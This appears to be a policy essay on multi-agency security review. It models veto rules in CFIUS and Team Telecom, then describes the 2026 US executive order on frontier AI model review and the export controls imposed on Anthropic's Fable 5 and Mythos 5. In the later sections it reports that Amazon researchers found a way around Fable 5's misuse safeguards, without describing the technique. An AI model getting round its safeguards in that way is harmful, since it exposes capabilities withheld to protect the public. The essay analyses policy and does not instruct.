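Neither CFIUS nor Team Telecom publishes an estimate of how many dangerous cases it clears or how many harmless ones it stops, and such estimates would be very hard to make. A small model using only invented numbers can at least show what each decision rule would do if the agencies behaved in a certain way.

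### A model of the decision rules

Suppose each agency has a 60 percent chance of spotting the danger in a dangerous case and a 5 percent chance of mistakenly objecting to a harmless one. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so one agency's error doesn't make another's more likely.

If any single objection blocks a case, three agencies miss a danger only when all three overlook it. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent. They clear a harmless case only if none of them objects by mistake. The chance of that is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 percent, so they wrongly block about 14 percent of harmless cases.

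| Agencies and rule | Dangers missed | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One agency decides | 40% | 5% |
| Three agencies, one objection blocks | 6.4% | 14% |
| Three agencies, majority needed to block | 35% | 0.7% |
| Nine agencies, one objection blocks | 0.03% | 37% |
| Nine agencies, two objections needed to block | 0.4% | 7% |
| Nine agencies, majority needed to block | 27% | 0.003% |

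Giving each of nine agencies a veto almost eliminates missed dangers, but it blocks more than a third of harmless cases. A majority vote among three agencies hardly ever blocks a harmless case, but it misses nearly as many dangers as one agency working alone. Requiring two objections out of nine misses fewer dangers and blocks fewer harmless cases than giving three agencies a veto each, though neither committee uses that rule.

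Whether the extra vetoes are worthwhile depends on how common dangerous cases are. If 10 cases out of 200 were dangerous, three agencies with vetoes would miss 0.6 of them on average and block 27 harmless ones. Nine agencies would miss almost none and block 70 harmless ones. The six extra agencies would block about 68 more harmless cases for each extra dangerous case they caught. That could be a good trade if a missed case would cripple a weapons programme, but a bad one if the government could easily fix the damage later.

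CFIUS eases this trade-off because one member's objection at the end of the review opens an investigation instead of blocking the deal. Suppose the agencies look harder during the investigation, so that each has a 90 percent chance of spotting a danger and a 1 percent chance of objecting wrongly. Even if one objection could still block a deal at that stage, nine agencies would wrongly block only about 3 percent of harmless cases and would still miss only 0.03 percent of dangers. They would hold 37 percent of harmless cases for a second period, but that delay would do much less harm than losing the deals. This calculation assumes that officials examine the case afresh in the investigation. They would gain little from repeating their earlier reasoning for another 45 days.

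In the model, a review also takes longer when more agencies must sign off. Suppose each agency takes 20 days on average, and its time follows an exponential distribution, in which most answers come fairly quickly but a few take much longer. With three agencies working at once, the first answer arrives after an average of 20 ÷ 3 days, the second 20 ÷ 2 days later, and the last 20 days after that. Waiting for all three therefore takes about 37 days on average. Waiting for nine takes about 57, even though each agency still averages 20 days.

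Three agencies would all finish within 45 days in 72 percent of cases, and nine would do so in 37 percent. If each agency waited for the previous one to finish before starting, the average time would rise to 60 days for three agencies and 180 for nine. Whether agencies work in parallel therefore matters more than how many there are. Most real CFIUS reviews, however, end at or near the deadline, so these figures illustrate how delays add up and are not a forecast.

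### When agencies make the same mistakes

The weakest part of the model is its assumption that agencies make mistakes independently. Both committees rely on the Director of National Intelligence for a threat assessment. If the assessment leaves out a buyer's link to a foreign army, every agency that relies on it may miss the link.

Suppose the assessment omits the danger in 20 percent of dangerous cases, and that no agency objects when it does. In the other dangerous cases, each agency has a 75 percent chance of spotting the danger, so its overall chance is still 60 percent. Three agencies with vetoes would now miss 21 percent of dangers, and nine would miss 20 percent. The six extra agencies would catch almost nothing more, because none of them could find what the assessment had left out. The Director could do more good by having a second team of analysts look for gaps.

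Shared mistakes also reduce the harm from extra vetoes. If most mistaken objections come from the same alarming sentence in the assessment, the agencies behave more like a single agency. They tend to object to the same harmless cases, so adding more agencies blocks fewer new ones.

Deference has a similar effect. The lead agency usually knows the file best, so a busy official at another agency may reasonably accept its conclusion. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan examines an extreme version of this problem in the Sanhedrin, the court that tried capital cases under Talmudic law, which acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. Dewan argues that this rule makes sense if someone may have captured the court, because judges who follow orders or defer to a dominant member will all vote the same way whether or not the defendant is guilty, while a single dissent suggests that the judges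 were thinking for themselves.

The same reasoning applies to a unanimous clearance. If nine agencies judge independently, they are about 2,400 times as likely to clear a harmless case unanimously as a dangerous one. If there is a one-in-ten chance that eight of them copied the lead agency, they are only about 16 times as likely to do so. In this example, an eight-to-one split in favour of clearing the case would be better evidence of safety than unanimity, with a ratio of 84, because the split could not have come from copying.

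This result applies only loosely to CFIUS. The calculation treats all agencies as equally well informed, but a lone objector may be the only member that understands the problem. Dewan's strongest result also requires the captured judges' verdict to contain no information about guilt, whereas a lead agency that has studied a case carefully does provide information, even if eight others copy it. Still, nine sign-offs are worth much less if nobody can tell how many agencies studied the case themselves.

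An agency might also do less work because it expects the others to catch any danger. The drop in effort would have to be large to cancel the benefit of extra vetoes. Each of nine agencies would have to spot fewer than 26 percent of dangers before the nine together missed more than three diligent agencies that each spot 60 percent. That could happen if most members had no staff who understood the technology under review.

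Specialised knowledge is a reason to keep a single-agency veto. If only the Department of Defense can recognise that the Navy depends on a certain factory, adding eight other agencies won't reveal the danger, and under majority voting Defense would have to persuade four of them. With a veto, Defense can act on what it knows. The value of joint review therefore comes mostly from agencies knowing different things, which the model leaves out because it treats agencies as interchangeable.

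### What theories of vetoes and juries add

Political scientists have studied vetoes mostly in legislatures. George Tsebelis, who developed the theory of veto players, defined them as people or bodies whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. In general, change becomes harder as their number grows and as their preferences move further apart. But adding a veto player whose views lie between those of the existing ones doesn't make change harder, because the new player would accept any change they all accept.

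For example, suppose Commerce would clear a deal with mild conditions, Justice wants stronger ones, and Defense wants the strongest. If all three must agree, the deal goes ahead only on terms that satisfy Defense. Adding Homeland Security changes those terms only if it is more demanding than Defense. The most cautious member largely determines how strict such a committee is, however many members it has.

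The effect of a veto also depends on what happens if the agencies cannot agree, so two laws that both require "joint agency agreement" could have opposite effects on safety. If a company needs every agency's approval to go ahead, each veto makes approval harder. If the company may go ahead unless every agency agrees to stop it, each veto makes stopping it harder, because the least worried agency can let it proceed.

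Research on juries raises the subtler problem that the voting rule may change what members are willing to say. The common belief that requiring a unanimous verdict protects innocent defendants depends largely on the assumption that jurors simply vote according to their impression of the evidence, as *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) points out. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer 1998) had already questioned that assumption.

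In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, a juror reasons that a vote matters only if it would change the verdict. When conviction requires unanimity, a vote can change the verdict only if every other juror votes to convict. A juror with doubts may then conclude that the others must have seen strong evidence of guilt, and vote to convict. If all the jurors reason like this, they can convict a defendant whose guilt most of them privately doubted. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that unanimity could lead to more convictions of innocent people and more acquittals of guilty ones.

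On a security committee, clearing a case corresponds to convicting a defendant, because it is the decision that needs everyone's agreement. If one case in 20 is dangerous, as assumed earlier, an agency that notices a warning sign should put the chance of danger at about 39 percent. That chance falls to about 10 percent if the agency learns that two others looked independently and found nothing, and to less than a tenth of a percent if eight others did. An official on a large committee therefore has a defensible reason to keep quiet about a weak warning. But if the other eight officials reasoned the same way, their silence is not evidence of safety, and the committee may clear a case that worried several of its members.

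Coughlan defended unanimity by accounting for mistrials and communication between jurors, both of which are normal in real courts. When jurors cannot agree, the usual result is a mistrial and perhaps a new trial, so one dissenter does not set the defendant free. Jurors also talk before they vote, so a juror with doubts can mention them and find out whether anyone else shares them, instead of guessing what the others think from how they might vote.

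CFIUS resembles Coughlan's jury more than Feddersen and Pesendorfer's. An objection at the end of the review leads to an investigation, much as a hung jury leads to a new trial, so an agency can raise a doubt without deciding the case. The agencies also have weeks to share information. These features should make officials more willing to speak up, if the committee treats a first objection as an ordinary request for a closer look.

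The comparison is weaker in that jurors mostly want the same thing, a correct verdict, while agencies have different duties. The Trade Representative may care more than the Treasury about protecting an industry, and an agency that wants a particular result can exaggerate its evidence or withhold some of it. Feddersen later studied how voting rules affect discussion. He said in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) that unanimity did not seem to promote discussion "as well as some people have thought." An agency that can block a decision has less need to persuade anyone. The written risk-based analysis that CFIUS requires should help counter this.

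### The carriers that nobody checked

Team Telecom's clearest public failure was its weak oversight of companies after the agencies had made their decisions. In June 2020, two months after President Trump made Team Telecom a formal committee, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Threats to U.S. Networks*, a report on telecommunications companies owned by the Chinese government. It found that the FCC and Team Telecom, then still informal, had done little to oversee these companies, some of which had operated in the United States for nearly 20 years.

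Two of the carriers, China Telecom Americas and ComNet, had signed security agreements with the agencies in the 2000s. In more than a decade, officials made only a handful of visits to check whether the two companies were complying. A third carrier, China Unicom Americas, had never signed an agreement, so officials had no terms to enforce. In 2021 and 2022, the FCC revoked all three carriers' right to provide service.

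This history shows that a committee can be slow with new applicants and inattentive to companies it has already approved. The informal group kept China Mobile waiting for years while three other Chinese carriers stayed on American networks with little supervision. The withdrawals don't prove that the agencies were wrong to accept those carriers. The government's view of China changed greatly between the early 2000s and 2020, so a company that looked acceptable at first could look dangerous later.

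More sign-offs would not have fixed this, since another agency's approval in 2007 would not have paid for an inspection in 2012. They might even have made things worse, because the group's three employees would have had to spend more time obtaining them.

The 2020 executive order addressed part of the problem by letting the formal committee review licences that the FCC has already granted and recommend that the FCC change or revoke them. The members can start such a review by majority vote, so one reluctant agency cannot block it. This is a good use of majority rule, because requiring consensus would favour the company that already has a licence.

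It is less clear whether the formal committee monitors companies better. The Justice Department has many security agreements, but their number only measures its workload. Public records of inspections and their results would be better evidence of how well it does that work.

### Monitoring by CFIUS

CFIUS reports more about its monitoring. At the end of 2025, it was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. During the year it terminated 23 and made material changes to four. Its monitoring agencies made 40 site visits, in which officials interviewed executives and ordinary employees, inspected records and computer systems, and tested whether the company was restricting access.

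Even if each visit covered a different agreement, the visits reached no more than about 17 percent of them. At that rate, officials would take nearly six years to cover every agreement once, or three years at the 2024 rate of 79 visits.

Besides visits, CFIUS monitors companies through regular company reports, outside audits, independent monitors, online reviews, and government-approved security officers or directors. For some conditions, these may be better than a visit. For example, an auditor can confirm that a company still stores its data in the United States without anyone from the Treasury travelling there. But most of these methods depend on information from people the company employs or pays, so an occasional inspection by officials remains a valuable check.

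Suppose that one in 20 of the 234 agreements, or about 12, has a violation that only a visit would reveal. If officials chose companies at random, 40 visits would find about two of these violations and 79 would find about four. Officials can find more violations by visiting the riskiest companies, but halving the number of visits probably still lets some continue for longer.

Penalties are also hard to interpret. Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* notes that the committee disclosed no civil penalties for 2025, after a substantial number of enforcement actions in 2024. Companies may have behaved better, officials may have found fewer violations because they made fewer visits, or the committee may have preferred to fix problems quietly. CFIUS acknowledges that many violations do not lead to a penalty.

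Agencies also monitor agreements jointly. Since 2019, the Treasury has assigned itself and at least one other agency to each one. The other agency can contribute expertise that the Treasury lacks, such as knowledge of how a weapons supplier should protect its designs. As in the original review, each agency may rely on the other to notice problems.

Consensus probably adds to this workload. When one agency objects to a deal and the others want to clear it, the easiest compromise is often a condition that lets the objecting agency sign. Officials may then have to monitor that condition for years. If they lack the time, the agency has given up its objection and nobody is checking whether the condition is met. A committee that reaches agreement through conditions therefore needs to budget for monitoring before it signs.

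### Why few refusals prove little

Presidents blocked two deals in 2025, out of 207 notices. That number doesn't show whether the reviews were careful, because it could mean either that CFIUS approves almost anything or that agencies had already removed the dangers through negotiation.

The count leaves out most of the committee's influence. Companies also abandoned seven deals for security reasons, and the committee cleared 15 notices with mitigation agreements, which brings the total where the review visibly changed the result to 24 cases, or about 12 percent. Some companies also restructure a deal before they file, or never propose it because their lawyers expect a refusal. A strict committee with a well-known policy might refuse almost nothing, since few companies would spend money on an application they expected to fail.

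A low count of refusals is also consistent with a lax committee. If one committee saw two dangerous deals in a year and stopped both, its annual report would look the same as that of a committee that saw ten, stopped two and cleared eight. The reports might go on looking the same if the harm from those eight deals took years to appear or stayed secret.

A high number of refusals would be just as ambiguous. The committee might be catching many dangers, or it might have one overly cautious member. Mistaken refusals are even harder to identify than mistaken approvals, because no one can observe whether a blocked deal would have been harmless.

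Some dangerous deals never reach the agencies, and adding sign-offs to the formal review would not help with those. In 2025, CFIUS identified thousands of possible transactions that nobody had reported to it. It looked into 90 of them, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for nine filings. One of the year's two prohibitions required Suirui International to give up Jupiter Systems, an American company that it had already bought without a CFIUS review. The figures don't measure how many of the other unreported transactions deserved attention.

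A better test would be to have experienced officials re-examine a random sample of cleared cases without knowing which agencies had objected. If they often found serious risks that the original reviewers had missed, a committee would have reason to change its methods. The same officials could examine cases that ended in refusal or long delay, to see whether the evidence justified the refusal or delay. Neither committee appears to publish reviews like these.

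### What the Ralls decision added

Agencies can correct each other's mistakes only if one of them notices. The company under review often knows more about its own business than any agency, so it may be the best source of corrections, but it can offer them only if it knows what the agencies are worried about.

Ralls Corporation, a Chinese-owned company, bought four small firms that were developing wind farms in Oregon, as Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014) explains. CFIUS restricted Ralls's access to the sites and halted construction, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell in 2012. Ralls had given CFIUS evidence and spoken with its officials, but its lawsuit centered on the government's failure to show it the evidence behind the decision.

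The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for Ralls in July 2014. It held that before the President prohibits a deal, the government must tell the company what it intends to do, give it access to the unclassified evidence, and let it rebut that evidence. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the judges wrote that Ralls's earlier chance to present its own evidence was "plainly not enough" because Ralls could not address concerns it had never heard. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2014) called the decision a landmark.

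Rebuttal mainly helps prevent needless holds. If an agency objects that a turbine would overlook a training range, and the company can show that a hill stands between them, the agency may drop its objection. In the model, if companies could overturn half of all mistaken blocks, nine agencies with a veto each would wrongly stop about 18 percent of harmless cases instead of 37 percent. Rebuttal can also help officials find real dangers, because a company's answer may be evasive or reveal a fact they didn't know.

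The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014) does not require the President to reveal sensitive thinking about national security, and it does not give companies a right to classified evidence. If the crucial fact is in a classified part of the threat assessment, the company can receive everything the ruling guarantees and still not know what to rebut.

The court allowed the government to provide this process while CFIUS has the case, so the President does not have to hold a separate hearing. That makes sense because CFIUS compiles the record the President relies on, and its staff still have time to correct it. But the company then has to respond within the committee's schedule. If officials send the evidence near the end of an investigation, as they did with some of their concerns about Nippon Steel's bid, the company may have very little time to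 reply.

It is also unclear which companies the ruling protects. The judges found that Ralls had constitutionally protected property because it had already completed its purchase and owned the wind farm firms under state law. They rejected the argument that Ralls had lost its rights by not asking for approval first. A buyer that has not yet completed its deal may have a weaker claim, though Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* notes that the court seemed to leave the question open.

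After the ruling, a lower court ordered CFIUS to give Ralls its unclassified information and factual findings, consider the company's written reply, and send the President an updated recommendation, as Wiley reported in *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. The government handed over a large amount of material and claimed executive privilege, which protects some confidential communications within the executive branch, over parts of only two documents. At least in that case, the government could safely have given the company most of this material before the President's decision.

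Courts remain a slow way to correct the agencies. CFIUS's own order against Ralls lasted only 57 days before the President's order replaced it, and the appeals court did not rule until almost two years later. The court agreed to consider challenges to such orders even after the orders expire, because otherwise no case could finish in time. A company that needs an answer within weeks still has to persuade the agencies. A company that withdraws under pressure never receives a presidential order like the one Ralls challenged.

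## How the United States divided AI model review among agencies in 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, divided AI model review among six agencies and White House offices. It set no rule for settling disagreements between them, and the United States still had no committee like CFIUS for AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models under export control law, which it could do without any other agency's signature. The government therefore handled new models in 2026 partly through a voluntary process shared by several agencies and partly through one department's power to act alone.

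### Who does what under the order

The signed order was milder than some officials had wanted. According to Just Security, the director of the National Economic Council had suggested vetting AI models before release "just like an FDA drug". Just Security also reported that President Trump withdrew an earlier draft hours before a signing ceremony in May over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China.

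Section 3 of the order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack or defend computer systems, and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government early access to the most capable models. The Secretaries of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security share responsibility for both tasks. Defense acts through the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence. Homeland Security acts through the Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

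| Task | Who is responsible | Who must be consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the classified tests | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, NIST |
| Set the threshold for a covered frontier model | NSA Director | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA Director, other Defense officials as appropriate |
| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with developers | National Cyber Director, science adviser, NIST |
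| Decide whether a particular model is covered | "The Federal Government" | Not stated |
| Choose the partners that get early access | Developers and the government together | Not stated |
| Settle a disagreement between agencies | Not stated | Not stated |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the Commerce Department. The National Cyber Director coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House.

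The Treasury helps run a test of hacking ability. Herrera and Nolan (2026) explain in *The week that changed AI* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been leading the administration's response to Mythos, a model that Anthropic first shared in April, largely because cyberattacks using it could threaten the financial system. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the Treasury as the lead agency for the framework and the NSA as the lead for the tests, though the order itself names no lead for either.

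The order puts the NSA Director in charge of the threshold. The Director has to consult other officials, but none of them can block the Director's choice. This avoids the delay that a determined objector can cause in CFIUS, but it also means that fewer people can correct a mistake, particularly since the tests are classified. The Treasury and NIST help design the tests, but the order doesn't require the Director to consult either of them about the threshold. Of the officials the Director must consult, the science adviser probably has the most reason to worry that too low a threshold would slow harmless releases.

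Deciding whether a particular model crosses the threshold is separate from setting it, and the order leaves that decision to the government as a whole. The NSA would presumably make it, but its testers might think a model falls just short while CISA's think it doesn't. CFIUS could send such a dispute to the President, and Team Telecom's members could vote. The AI order provides for neither, and it gives CISA no procedure for recording an objection. White House staff could step in, since all these officials work for the President, but they would have no deadline for doing so.

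### What the 30 days cover

Under the White House order, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". These partners might be banks or power companies that want to fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers find them. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, although people often describe the period as 30 days before public release.

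Suppose a developer plans to release a model to a group of hospitals on October 1 and to the public on November 15. The government could have access from September 1. The order doesn't require or limit the six-week gap between the two releases, so officials who wanted more time could ask the developer to keep the model at the partner stage longer without exceeding the 30 days.

The developer starts the clock by handing over the model, so there is no equivalent of Team Telecom's completeness determination. The order also has no provision for tolling. If the testers are still working on day 30, nothing in the order stops the developer from going ahead. The agencies don't have to produce a joint recommendation or sign a certificate, so a disagreement among them cannot formally delay a release. One agency could still delay it informally by asking the company to wait, if the company thought it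 unwise to refuse.

The Congressional Research Service says the process could miss a dangerous model if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also notes that the order relies on existing funding and does not make clear which organisations should do the technical work. Requiring more agencies to sign off would not help with any of these problems and could make a shortage of time worse. The 30 days allowed for the review are only two-thirds of CFIUS's first review period, and CFIUS rarely finishes early.

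### The export controls of June 2026

The first big test came before the framework existed, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites multiple sources who said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the week-old order.

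Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. The warning that set off the government's response came on June 11, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, happened to mention the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to speak to Bessent. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) points out that Bessent did not directly oversee AI testing.

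An Anthropic source told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government called at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat. An official said the administration had by then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

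Officials from several agencies had taken part in the discussions. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a Politico account of tense calls between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and officials including Bessent, Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. But there is no public sign that the agencies voted or wrote a joint risk analysis. The department that acted was Commerce, which has only a consulting role in section 3 of the order.

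### Why the agencies and the company disagreed

The two sides gave different accounts of June 12. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Amodei had refused to fix the problem. Officials described the controls as a last resort, and one accused the company of "recklessness". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the first call. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

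They also disagreed about the danger. Administration officials believed the bypass made Fable 5's full hacking abilities available. Anthropic said it exposed only routine defensive abilities, and that weaker, publicly available models did just as well on the same tasks. Both sides could have been sincere, because an official who thinks mainly about the worst a model might do will judge a partial safeguard failure more harshly than an engineer who compares it with what attackers already have.

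Other concerns may have influenced the decision. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a fear that China could access the models and copy their abilities. Anthropic had also given more organisations access to Mythos, and the Washington Post reported that the administration suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, but Sacks denied that this had anything to do with the controls, according to Fortune (2026).

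A joint review would probably have separated these concerns. Under CFIUS's rules, an agency that wants conditions has to identify the risk in writing and explain why its measures are necessary. If officials had done that, Anthropic could have responded to a specific risk, and other agencies could have asked why a concern about China required blocking a user in Canada. But such a review could also have left people able to exploit a dangerous weakness for weeks. The case for letting one department act first is strongest when a model has already been released.

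### The legal authority for the controls

Commerce restricted Fable 5 with an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the legal basis was novel and uncertain. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Whether Commerce had the authority to restrict Fable 5 depends partly on whether a company "releases" a model by letting someone use it.

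The essay gives several reasons to doubt that it does. People who use Fable 5 over the internet send it questions and receive answers, but they never see its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country.

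Commerce could respond that access to a model might eventually reveal much of what it can do, because a rival could ask it an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the replies. The essay calls this argument unconvincing because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The letter also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. That statute may suit AI better, but Commerce would still have to show that using a model amounts to exporting it.

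A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Ralls had won the right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it before a final decision, but Anthropic appears to have lost access to its own market within hours of first hearing the charge. The Ralls decision would not have settled what Anthropic was entitled to, because it concerned a presidential order about property that a company had already bought.

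### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. The talks reached an impasse by June 16 but continued, and Lutnick met Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that the company had made "significant progress" and could give Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1.

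Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the meantime the company trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious weaknesses quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

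These promises look much like mitigation in a CFIUS case, but a CFIUS agreement follows a written analysis, and the committee assigns officials to monitor it. According to Wingrove and Metz, it was still unclear in late June what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government. A developer in that position can't tell whether its next offer will be enough, and officials at different agencies may disagree about whether it is.

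The government went from the 1 p.m. call to a formal restriction in less than four and a half hours, then took 18 days to remove it completely. The same imbalance could arise under many arrangements. If one agency can stop a release but several must be satisfied before it resumes, a mistaken stop will last much longer than it took to impose. The public record does not show which agencies had to be satisfied here, so disagreement among them may have had little to do with the delay. Anthropic also needed time to build and test the new filter.

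### The framework of August 2026

On August 3, an official confirmed to CBS News that the administration had finished the voluntary framework, without describing its contents. The next day, officials showed it to invited companies. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9, officials had earlier shared a draft with industry and received edits, but the people at the meeting could not scan or photograph the final version. Outsiders therefore know the framework mostly from the memories of unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings.

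Axios' *Scoop* (August 4, 2026), the fullest account, reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", so a developer might struggle to predict whether its model is covered. The executive order based coverage on a measured level of cyber capability, but the threshold is classified, so it may not help a developer much either.

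Under the framework, the government would reportedly keep each model in a high-security environment, restrict employees' access and record who used it. A government store of unreleased models would attract spies, a risk that the Congressional Research Service also raises. Every additional agency with access would give them another possible way in. Joint review of an AI model therefore adds a security risk that joint review of a company's ownership structure mostly lacks.

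Various administration officials, rather than a single office, would carry out the review. That suggests some kind of joint assessment, but the published accounts don't establish who must agree before the government tells a developer that it has no concerns. Team Telecom also keeps its members' votes confidential, but anyone can look up its voting rule and how many days it has to complete a review. A developer that wasn't in the August meetings couldn't look up either of these for the AI review.

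Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close as possible to the version they would release. This should make the tests more relevant, because late changes to a model or its safeguards can alter how it behaves. But testing a nearly finished model also leaves less time to fix any problems before release. If testers find a serious weakness on day 25 and the developer needs three weeks to train a new safeguard, the developer must either delay the release by at least 16 days or release the model with a known weakness. Testing an earlier version would give both sides more time, but the results might not apply to the finished model.

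The administration did not publish the framework at the time. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies that hadn't been briefed might not take part because they knew too little about the framework. Stan (2026) described a coalition from the left and right that wanted it published, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. CBS News reported that it was still unpublished on September 10, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

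There may be good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on questions it had seen, and an adversary could learn what the government finds hard to defend against. Those reasons don't apply to which agencies decide, when the 30 days start, or how to challenge a finding. Team Telecom has published the equivalent information since 2020, even though it handles classified intelligence.

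### Who tests the models, and how long it takes

The Commerce Department's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. The executive order doesn't name CAISI. CAISI's formal influence comes through the Director of NIST, whom the three lead departments must consult about the tests and the framework.

CAISI does more in practice than that suggests. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, those agreements did not make the results public or include every leading developer. After the June controls, CAISI researchers tested the old and new versions of Fable 5's safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

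If that account is right, the government's own specialists thought well of the original safeguards, even though Commerce, their parent department, had treated them as inadequate. The specialists may still have considered the weakness serious, because safeguards can be strong overall and fail in one important way. Anthropic also says the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Evidently, a developer could cooperate with one part of the government for weeks and still face an order from another part three days after release.

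There is little evidence on how long reviews take. OpenAI showed the government its GPT-5.6 model before launch and, at the government's request, released it on June 26 only to a small group of partners. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

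| Model | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, limited release to reported clearance | June 26 | July 8 | 12 |
| Mythos 5, controls to first partial approval | June 12 | June 26 | 14 |
| Fable 5, controls to full removal | June 12 | June 30 | 18 |

All three are shorter than 30 days, but none measures a review under the August framework. The GPT-5.6 figure excludes any testing before June 26, and the other two measure how long it took to undo a restriction. Senior officials also gave these cases unusual attention. The Commerce Secretary negotiated personally with one company's founders and could not do that for every model, so later reviews might be slower. They might also be faster, once the agencies have agreed on tests and know what to look for.

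The government does not appear to have published how many models it has reviewed since August or how long the reviews took. CFIUS's annual figures are imperfect, but they show that its typical case lasts until the deadline. Without similar figures for AI, outsiders cannot tell whether agencies normally take the full 30 days, rarely take that long, or get around the limit by asking for a slower public release.

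### Whether the system is voluntary in practice

The administration says developers choose to take part. The order calls the framework voluntary, and section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. Officials also say they restricted Anthropic's models only after hours of trying to get the company to cooperate.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the system voluntary "in name only". He argues that the June controls showed every developer what could happen if it refused a request, and that OpenAI's limited release two weeks later showed the threat was working. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that a President could use the same secret process to favour one company over another, or to decide which political party's staff got early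 access to a powerful model.

Critics on the right have made a similar complaint. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" that could be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes it as the worst version of licensing, because the government acted after release and without agreed thresholds.

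The developers have been more careful. OpenAI complied with the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news". Anthropic obeyed the June order but disputed it, warning that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases because no developer can make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute. Both companies had strong reasons to stay on good terms with the government, so their public statements may understate their objections.

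The order's promise not to create a licensing system limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already had under other laws. Conner sees the June controls as contradicting that promise, but the order can be voluntary while export controls remain available against a company that declines to cooperate. That legal question is fairly easy. It is harder to tell whether cooperation is voluntary in practice, because a company's decision depends on what it expects officials to do. A source told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

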